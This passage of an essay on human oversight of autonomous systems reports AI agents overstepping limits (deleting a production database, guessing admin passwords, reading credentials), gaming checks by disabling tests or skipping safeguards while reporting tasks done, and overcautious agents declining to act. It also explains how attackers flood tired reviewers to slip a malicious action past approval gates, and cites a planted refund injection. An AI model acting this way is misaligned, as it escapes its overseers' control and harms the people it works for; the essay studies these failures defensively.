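Waiting caused harm on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker advises the car but does not steer it. Waymo had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

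The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars stood still at intersections while they waited. Fortune reported that some stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of an intersection and drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five at the traffic light outside his apartment.

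Most of the detail comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. In the first, Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions, including one about how many cars had stopped. Three weeks earlier, it had refused to give that number, calling it a trade secret. The second is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

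| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From about noon | Traffic lights begin to fail. Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals for the first hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They have to move it so that other crews can get in. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
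| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or call them back. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of Waymo incidents than at any other time that day. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the remaining cases. The number of stops overstates the effect of the confirmation checks, because Waymo included cars that stopped for ordinary congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour. The city counted 42 reported incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but this probably understates the disruption because its staff were too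 busy to write reports. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The backlog also delayed emergency dispatchers, who most urgently needed the stopped cars moved. They phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

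### Why the cars stopped

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that several experts at first thought the blackout had cut cellular service, which would have left the cars unable to ask anyone for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which can compound delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When that happens, a remote worker who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is waiting for an answer.

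Waymo says the cars stopped because too many requests came in at once. A high share of the stopped cars later drove on, which fits this explanation better than a lasting loss of contact, although the account rests on Waymo's own records. The surge can't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two and a half hours earlier. That car must have stopped for some other reason or waited in a smaller queue.

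Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. Two months later, in February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That ratio can work well when cars need help at different times, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem within an hour. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it had per operating car.

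Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request confirmation less often. Its January filing reported an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) later quoted Waymo's director of product management as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the company's view, giving this authority back to the cars made its service safer.

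That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how often remote workers have told cars not to cross. Seven robotaxi and self-driving companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose even how often remote staff help their cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report also cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information, so the check can fail.

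Officials have mostly focused on preparing for emergencies. Both state regulators said they were looking into the blackout, and San Francisco asked them to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo representative conceded at the March hearing that "we did not perform well". After Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked California for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

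### Late answers and careless answers

Waymo's remote workers answered too late during the blackout, but nothing in the accounts suggests that they approved requests without looking. A reviewer can also fail by answering promptly without reading the request. The two failures are easy to confuse because rushed reviews hide the delay. If the reviewer in the queue example spends ten seconds on each request instead of three minutes, capacity rises from 20 to 360 requests an hour and the backlog disappears, so a manager who looks only at waiting times will think the problem is solved.

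The best measurements of careless approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. The stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to say no when they have something substantial to read.

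Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. But fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure, since about 83 per cent of testers let the dangerous command through even early in a session.

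The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, so an engineer responsible for a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing these requests with automated review. Even so, the figures are low enough that a company shouldn't count an approval gate as a safeguard until it has planted some dangerous requests and measured how many its reviewers catch.

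Frequent approval requests also lead people to give authority back to the agent. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. The approval requirement was supposed to narrow the agent's authority, but these users' agents ended up with more than they would have had if only a few dangerous commands had required approval.

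### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If people read less carefully as requests pile up, asking them about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. Guard software gives each action of a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets the action run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests ℓ already reviewed:

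r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with C = 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one. Reliability is down to 60 per cent after 45 reviews and reaches its floor of 20 per cent after 65.

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand and deliberately chose many hard ones, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. The labels class 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and the last two groups count as dangerous. A dangerous action gets through if the guard fails to escalate it or if the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the guard's misses and adds to the reviewer's, so the best setting lies in between:

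| Reviewer capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The fatigue in this model is simulated, and Turan states that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. The model can still be used to compare remedies. At a capacity of 25, choosing the best threshold instead of escalating everything cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 57 to 42 per cent. Doubling the capacity to 50 and still escalating everything does slightly better, at 39 per cent. In this model, combining the two remedies works far better than either alone.

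Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but not the assumption that they start out perfect. If a fresh reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions and a tired one catches 5 per cent, the guard's judgement matters much more than the model implies. The formula also leaves out delay and any recovery after a break, and the queue calculation leaves out reviewers' carelessness.

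An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalates 88 per cent of routine actions sends the reviewer 44 requests for every 50 routine actions. This exceeds the reviewer's capacity of 25 by 19, and the malicious action gets through about 40 per cent of the time as a result. A guard that escalates only 26 per cent doesn't wear the reviewer out until the attacker has sent about 100 routine actions. Security teams have long known this tactic from floods of false alerts.

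### Reducing the load

The simplest remedy is to ask about fewer actions. Halving the share of actions that need approval, from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent, cuts the mean time to a decision from 15 minutes to five. But somebody has to decide which requests to drop, and the agent will then either take those actions without asking or be barred from them. Turan had a language model stand in for human reviewers and label the 125 actions in three roles. It classed 45 as safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Human reviewers may agree more or less than that, but a company can't expect the right list to be obvious. It makes sense to keep approval first for actions that nobody can undo, because a payment abroad needs a reviewer's attention more than a compensable credit does.

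Asking people to approve a whole plan also reduces the number of requests, and the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people take such requests more seriously. This works only if the agent then keeps to the plan. According to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. But an agent that meets an obstacle may depart from the plan, so the harness has to hold it to the approved steps and make any departure trigger a new request.

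Batching lets one decision settle many similar requests. If the 60 requests after the login failure are all about whether to retry once the service is back, the reviewer can answer in three minutes instead of three hours. Waymo's blackout marking is similar in that one decision about a region replaces a separate check at every intersection. But a wrong answer then applies to the whole batch, and a request that only looks like the others goes through with them. A batch of credits should at least show the total and any account that has never been paid before.

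Automated first review uses another model to sort the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. If every such block went to the reviewer in the queue example, 1,000 harmless actions an hour would produce 85 requests with the first stage alone, which is four times what one person can clear. With both stages, they would produce four requests.

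The second stage raised the share of missed actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic considers this kind of review better than none, but possibly worse for someone who checks every command carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

In the later experiment, a version of this classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a hurried reviewer adds almost nothing to the classifier. Reviewers are more useful if the classifier leaves them few enough requests to study properly. The classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But the classifier is a language model, so a phrasing that gets past it once may work in every session.

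Adding reviewers helps most with delay. With a second reviewer, the backlog no longer grows at 25 requests an hour, and the mean time to a decision is about five minutes. After the 60 extra requests, with the ordinary 16 an hour still arriving, two reviewers clear the backlog in two and a half hours instead of 15. Having enough staff for a surge means they would be idle much of the rest of the time. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require such backup for robotaxis, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Backup staff also need to know the work, or they won't be ready to take over when a surge comes.

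Some remedies for carelessness make delay worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers to protect their attention and adding deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that make a reviewer stop and think. Suppose 16 requests arrive each hour. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each can keep up, but if friction lengthens each review to four minutes, the reviewer clears only 15 an hour and the backlog grows. A company should therefore cut the number of requests before it slows down its reviewers.

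When a backlog forms anyway, staff should answer the most urgent requests first. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one waiting on an empty side street. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a system for prioritising such problems. Keeping a few staff out of the general queue would also help, so that a fire department can always reach someone.

### Narrowing in response to a flood

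A sudden rise in escalations can mean that an agent is malfunctioning or under attack, so restricting it further seems prudent. Claude Code does something similar: after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present. This is a sensible safeguard for a single agent with an attentive user, who has seen few requests until then and so should be relatively fresh. But by Anthropic's own figures, a fresh user misses most dangerous commands.

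Requiring more approvals in response to a backlog can prolong the backlog. Suppose a company has ten agents and one reviewer, who clears 20 requests an hour. The company normally requires approval for 1.6 per cent of the agents' actions, but it raises this to 2.5 per cent whenever ten requests are waiting and lowers it again only when the backlog has cleared. Random variation will eventually produce a backlog of ten, even if nothing is wrong. Requests then arrive at 25 an hour, faster than the reviewer can clear them. If the agents keep working while they wait, the chance that the backlog ever clears is (20/25)¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. In the other 89 per cent of cases, the stricter rule stays in force until someone intervenes.

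Refusing actions outright adds nothing to the reviewer's queue, but agents may try again. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that unlimited retries add load when capacity has fallen, and recommends limiting how much new work a system accepts and reserving capacity for recovery. If the company stops assigning new tasks after the login failure and requests fall from 16 to eight an hour as a result, the backlog of 60 clears in five hours instead of 15. Agents that have already started can still get the approvals they need to finish. Limiting new tasks is therefore a better response to a flood of requests than requiring approval for more actions.

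Limiting new work takes time to have an effect, though. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, and the city's reports of blocked streets peaked in the next two hours. Cars already out still had to cross dark intersections or find somewhere to park, and the remote staff still had a backlog. This fits Koopman's advice to suspend earlier, which the new alert should help Waymo follow.

An attacker can exploit either automatic response by provoking a flood of requests. If the flood shuts agents down, the attacker can stop the company's work, and if it makes the system approve requests without review, the attacker can gain authority. A company can protect itself by relaxing an approval requirement only on evidence from outside the request queue. For example, a utility's report that a district has lost power is a good reason to let driverless cars cross intersections with dark traffic signals there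 without asking, because nobody can trigger that report by making the cars send more requests.

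## What agents do when a route is closed

If a company refuses an agent's action outright, no reviewer has to read a request, but the agent still has its task and usually looks for another way to finish it. Under Premise 5, losing a permission doesn't change the rest of the agent's behaviour. This is often false of an agent that plans its own steps, even one with no incentive to avoid being stopped.

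Suppose an agent has to send a report to an outside client. It plans to scan the file for personal data, confirm that it may send the file, and then upload it, but the scanner doesn't respond. The agent can try again, use another scanner, ask someone or give up, and none of these lets an unchecked file leave the company. It can also skip the scan and upload the file. The client then gets the report and the task looks finished, but nobody has checked the file for personal data.

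The ceiling on harm still holds, because the agent could always have uploaded the file unscanned. But a sound agent doesn't normally take the most harmful course open to it, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what it will do next. If a₁ is the plan it would have followed and a₂ is the plan it turns to when a₁ is closed, closing a₁ makes matters worse whenever

h(a₂) > h(a₁).

Suppose the company learns that the scanning service may be keeping copies of files. It puts this risk at 1,000 euros per report and revokes the agent's access to the scanner. An unscanned upload would cost 20,000 euros on average. If the agent uploads the report anyway with probability q, the revocation helps only when 20,000q < 1,000, or q < 0.05. Also revoking the agent's right to upload makes q zero, but the report will be late.

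### How often agents drop a safeguard

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues gave seven models twelve kinds of task that require a protective step first: backing up a file before changing it, scanning before uploading, or checking access before querying a database. They judged each of the 756 runs by what happened to the files and data, regardless of what the agent reported.

Agents carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs when the protective step failed, and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. They still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a manager who checks only whether the work got done would miss most of them. After a failed protective step, agents carried on without the protection in 22 per cent of runs for database queries, 18 per cent for uploads and 10 per cent for changes to files. In the scanner example, an 18 per cent chance of an unscanned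 upload would cost 3,600 euros on average, more than three times the average cost of the risk the company removed.

Random faults hit the protective step less often, which probably explains part of the gap between 41 and 9. Agents also skipped safeguards in 84 of 251 fault-free runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a failure, but it ignored the safeguard from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a faulty protective step. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with that fault. Some of the models date from 2024, so newer agents may do better.

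A follow-up with four models and 1,296 runs suggests that replanning is the cause. Agents dropped the safeguard only after the model had seen the failure and produced a new response, never through steps already under way. The wording of the error made little difference. Agents dropped the safeguard in 43 of 143 runs when the message reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when it gave the status as unknown. In 68 runs, they carried on even though a verification tool had correctly reported that the safeguard was missing.

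DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the safeguard in 7 of 36 runs when the protective step could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Repeated failures matter when permissions are withdrawn because a step that needs a revoked permission fails on every attempt.

### Tying the safeguard to the effect

An agent told to scan a file before uploading it can lose that instruction when it makes a new plan. Ma, Li and colleagues therefore propose ARGUS, a system that attaches the requirement to the upload itself, so that no tool can upload the file without a valid scan, whichever route the agent takes. The scan is valid only for the contents and destination it covered, so editing the file afterwards invalidates it. For a change to a file, ARGUS checks that an intact copy of the original exists. The agent may make that copy with the backup service or an ordinary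 copying tool, but must make it before the change, since a later copy would preserve the changed version.

The test covered 864 runs with four models, with and without faults in the protective step. One group of agents had no defence, and a second faced a gate that blocked unprotected actions with a generic message. A third faced the same gate but was also told which safeguard was missing and how to supply it. All 97 losses of protection occurred without a defence, and none occurred in the 576 runs with a gate. A gate that no tool can bypass should prevent every loss, so this result shows that ARGUS covered every route in the test environment. Covering every route may be harder in a company with forgotten tools and old credentials.

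The guidance affected how many tasks the agents completed safely. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, although the statistical uncertainty is just wide enough to include no gain. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve, and Qwen Plus gained less. The agents had the same recovery tools with and without guidance, so those that failed under blocking alone mostly had a permitted route but didn't find it.

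### A failed tool and a revoked permission

A failed tool and a revoked permission can look identical to an AI agent, which gets an error where it expected a result and makes a new plan. A fault isn't evidence that the company objects to the action, so finding another route to the same result is good recovery. But a revocation is a deliberate decision, and another route may defeat its purpose, depending on why the company made it. If the company revoked access to one scanner because it distrusts the vendor, the agent may reasonably use a different scanner. If it revoked permission to upload because it suspects the client of fraud, the agent shouldn't email the file instead. The agent can't distinguish these cases from a bare error.

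Ma, Li and colleagues accept this distinction and treat stopping as correct once someone has revoked the agent's authority. But their replanning experiments used faults, so the 41 in 249 can't be read as a rate for revocations.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to fix software bugs and put barriers in the way, such as a source folder that the agent could read but not change. Some barriers could be removed only with outside help. In 98.6 per cent of runs with such a barrier, the agent saw enough evidence to know that it needed help, on average by about the eighth step. For the read-only folder, this evidence was a refused edit followed by, for example, a refused attempt to change the folder's permissions. After that point, agents made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of runs continued to the 80-step limit.

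Some agents tried to guess an administrator's password, read protected credentials or disable the tests that their fix had to pass. Agents made such attempts in 3.9 per cent of runs, always after they had seen enough to know they were stuck. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 18 per cent of its runs, and no other model exceeded 4.2 per cent. These figures include attempts that the system refused, so they don't measure damage.

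Agents may behave better when they can see that someone has decided against the action. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a server displayed a notice denying agents access, although their credentials still worked. The paper reports that Claude Code agents stopped even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the job, because they gave more weight to the server's policy. However, the job was only to check free disk space, so the agents had little reason to continue.

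### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the company's April 2026 deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, first encountered a credential mismatch, then decided to delete the volume, and only then looked for a token. Its rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

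When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It had not checked whether the live system used the same volume, and wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The objection is fair because a model writes such an explanation after the event and may give a plausible story instead of the real cause. The hosting company's account, by Abdelwahab, confirms the token and the deletion request but doesn't mention the mismatch, so the order of events depends on Crane's account.

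Railway stored the volume's own backups in the volume itself, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, car-rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings they couldn't find. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Railway also keeps separate backups offsite, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable to the customer.

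When a credential didn't work, the agent found another with far more authority. Neither Crane nor Railway reports that anyone had revoked a credential, so this isn't a case of withdrawal going wrong. But an agent could do the same thing at a company that revokes one key and leaves others in files the agent can read.

Controlled tests show a similar tendency. In the 544 scenarios of *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), agents often picked overly powerful tools. Each scenario offered three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and human reviewers discarded any task that the standard tools couldn't complete. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that agents picked the powerful tools more often after a tool had failed. That study reran the tasks on eight models with each tool's privilege level in its description, which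 cut the use of unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels mainly led agents to try the standard tools first, and agents still turned to the powerful ones when those failed. Labels therefore help least when a tool fails, as it does after an agent's permission to use it is revoked.

### What a blocked agent should be told

Designers disagree about how much to tell an agent whose action is refused. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, argue for telling it almost nothing. In their system, a gate outside the model checks every tool call, and if the gate refuses one, the model learns only that the step failed, not whether the tool was blocked or broken. They argue that an agent that sees the reason for a refusal can rephrase the command, try other tools or probe the rule's limits, and that an attacker steering the agent can do the same. They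 cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who adapted their attacks to the visible behaviour of 12 defences and broke each of them more than 90 per cent of the time. *Causality Laundering* (2026) adds that a denial itself can reveal protected information, which an agent may then pass on through a permitted action.

The drawback is that KAIJU treats a refusal like any other failed step, so it looks for alternative tools and cannot ask the user. The gate checks those tools too, so the agent can't exceed its permissions, but it may still reach the unwanted result by a route the gate allows. Guerin and Guerin count this persistence as a strength. In one of their examples, a conventional agent found that a software package was missing and asked whether to install it, while KAIJU found another way and answered in 32 seconds. Finding another way is useful when a package is missing, but it is a bad response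 when somebody has withdrawn a permission on purpose.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, take the opposite view. In their leading example, Alice asks an agent to refund 1,500 dollars to Bob, and a note planted in her transaction history tells it to pay Eve instead. The gate blocks the payment to Eve and explains that Alice's request doesn't support that recipient. The agent then pays Bob. They compared three ways of refusing an action on 70 cases:

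| What the agent learns | Finished the task after a denial | Triggered another denial | Attack succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reason | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
| Only that the gate denied the call | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Nothing | 34.9% | 76.7% | 2.9% |

Explaining the denial helped the agents and gave the attackers no visible advantage. But this was a small test on one model, with attacks written in advance, so it doesn't show whether explanations would help attackers who adapt to what they learn. KAIJU's comparison with a conventional agent measured only speed and completion, so it doesn't show how much protection its silence about denials adds.

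In a larger test with five models, *LEANGUARD* (2026) found a smaller benefit. Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. Agents met the missing requirement and then succeeded for 9.1 per cent of denied actions, up from 5.5 per cent. Overall task success went from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The most direct test of premise 5 is whether an explanation leads the agent to take a different unsafe action. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports no such switch in 31 revised plans, but with so few cases, the true rate could still be about 9 per cent.

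An explanation can also make an agent give up too easily. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) describes agents that received a detailed message after a tool fault and made no further calls, although they still had six tools available. The message included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked, which may be why they stopped.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) combines the two approaches. When the system blocks an operation, the program the agent is running gets an ordinary permission error, and the agent afterwards gets a note about the denial. This design suits cases where the program is malicious but the agent isn't, because the note can alert the agent to what the program tried to do. It offers less protection if an attacker's text is already steering the agent. Agents solved 72.9 per cent of tasks with the system and 71.5 per cent without it, but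 these figures are weak evidence about the note's value because the system disrupted only 0.25 per cent of harmless tool calls.

The two sides are partly arguing about different information. To stop, an agent needs to know which effect is now forbidden and what it may do instead. An attacker gains more from knowing how the gate recognises a forbidden action. A company could tell the agent that it may no longer send a particular report outside the company and should give it to a named colleague instead, without revealing which words or file types the gate looks for. The gate must still block the action regardless of the message, because 68 runs in the safeguard experiments continued after accurate warnings.

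### Offering a permitted alternative

Several systems already leave a blocked agent to find an alternative. *Sapien* (2026) returns denials to the agent so that users don't have to deal with them, and Anthropic describes Claude Code's automatic mode as blocking risky actions "while Claude looks for another route". This saves reviewers effort, but it works well only if the agent can find an acceptable route.

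Asking for help can be that route. Chen and colleagues repeated their runs after giving the agent a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after seeing enough to stop fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. Runs that used up all 80 steps fell from 34 to 6.7 per cent. Agents in the original runs could already end a task honestly by marking it unverified, but they had no explicit offer of help.

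The offer didn't work for every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 24 of the 29 runs that still contained unsafe requests, and the smaller Qwen3-Coder model asked for help in only a fifth of its runs. In ten other runs, agents handed over a temporary fault that another try would have cleared. Each handover also adds to somebody's workload. In 36 per cent of the handover messages, the agent left out part of what it had already done or checked. The transfer agent would have to tell the clerk that the debit had gone through, or the clerk might start the transfer again.

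Agents also resort to unsafe substitutes less often when they have a safe way to do the job itself. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, first with single responses and then with continuous control of a robot. When the scene offered a safe way to complete the task, unsafe actions fell from 18 to 8 per cent with single responses and from 40 to 25 per cent with robot control. This suggests that the models took some of the unsafe actions to finish the task, not out of indifference to the hazard. The models controlling a robot took the safe way in only 29 per cent of cases, and some declined to act at all.

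Agents are more likely to use an alternative if someone points it out. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), task completion rose from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent when agents received a message listing substitutes after a tool had silently failed, and they switched to a listed substitute about half the time. The study did not measure safety, so a company that supplies such a list has to check that each substitute keeps the safeguards of the tool it replaces. Otherwise, the list itself will lead agents to the unscanned upload.

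## When stopping is itself dangerous

An agent should stop when it has no acceptable way to continue. If it was preparing a report, stopping usually just delays the work. But Premise 3, which assumes that stopping makes nothing worse, may not hold if the agent is steering a vehicle or is halfway through a payment. In those cases, the company has to know what happens once nobody is in control.

### What makes a state safe

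A system can stop safely at a given moment only if everything that follows without control stays within acceptable limits. Let x be the state of the system and its surroundings when control ends. Let φ(x, t) be the state after a further time t in which nobody intervenes, and A the set of acceptable states. The hold time is

H(x) = the longest time for which φ(x, t) stays in A,

and x is a safe state if H(x) is longer than R, the time until someone able to take over does so.

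A car parked on level ground with its brake on has an almost unlimited hold time. The same car with the same settings may have a few seconds in the middle of a junction before another driver hits it, so an engineer can't tell from a machine's settings alone whether its state is safe. Some of Waymo's cars were left standing in the middle of junctions during the San Francisco blackout.

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors. If someone cuts the power, it falls within a second or so, perhaps onto a person. It can kneel safely indefinitely, but it has to stay powered and working for a few more seconds to get into that position.

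In a chemical reactor, the reaction can go on producing heat after the controls and the cooling have stopped. Suppose the contents then warm by 2 degrees a minute and become dangerous after a rise of 60 degrees. At a steady rate, the operators would have 30 minutes. But many reactions roughly double their speed with every 10 degrees, and the hold time is then

(10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁶) / 2 ≈ 7 minutes.

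The transfer agent's hold time is unlimited before the debit. After the debit, it lasts until B needs the money. If B's bill is due on Friday and a clerk can complete the transfer on Wednesday, the company can still stop the agent after the debit without much harm. It can't do so if the bill is due within the hour.

### Stop categories and shutdown sequences

Machine builders have long distinguished between cutting the power and bringing a machine to rest. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

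| Category | What happens to the machine | Closest equivalent for the transfer agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It loses power at once and coasts or drops to rest. | The company revokes the credential immediately. |
| 1 | It uses its power to stop, then loses power. | The agent makes the credit, then loses the credential. |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps its power. | The company pauses the agent and leaves the credential valid. |

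An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. Cutting the power is sometimes the slower way to stop. A heavy grinding wheel can spin for minutes without power, when its own motor might have braked it in seconds. But a category 1 stop relies on the controls, so it is a bad choice if they are what failed. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped. A company that suspects its agent is compromised has the same difficulty, because letting the agent make the credit means trusting it for one more step.

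In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) contrasts the button beside an escalator, which anyone may press, with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. A plant needs a sequence because its parts keep one another within limits. In one example, the operators of a reactor would stop feeding in raw materials, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction had died down, and only then turn off the pumps. If they stopped the stirrer while the feed was still running, unreacted material could build up and react all at once when someone restarted the stirrer. US process-safety rules require plants with highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for normal and emergency shutdowns. The procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign it to qualified operators.

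Even an escalator's stop button carries some risk, since a sudden stop can injure riders, but failing to press it can be much worse. Perez recounts how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Missing stops also seem to be common with AI. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and the models labelled roughly 80 per cent as having no stop.

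### Lac-Mégantic

Early on 6 July 2013, a runaway oil train derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Firefighters had shut down its only running locomotive an hour before it began to roll. The accident did not involve AI, but it shows how stopping a system can remove something that another safeguard needs. The main account is the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*.

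The train had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. Its engineer, working alone, parked it for the night at Nantes, on a downhill slope about seven miles from the town. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles, shut down four of the locomotives and left the lead one running.

Hand brakes are mechanical and need no power. The locomotives also have air brakes, which need compressed air from compressors that work only while a locomotive is running. The engineer tested whether the hand brakes would hold the train, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on. The train stayed put, so the hand brakes seemed sufficient. The railway's rules required nine hand brakes, but according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the train needed at least 17, and possibly 26, to hold without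 air.

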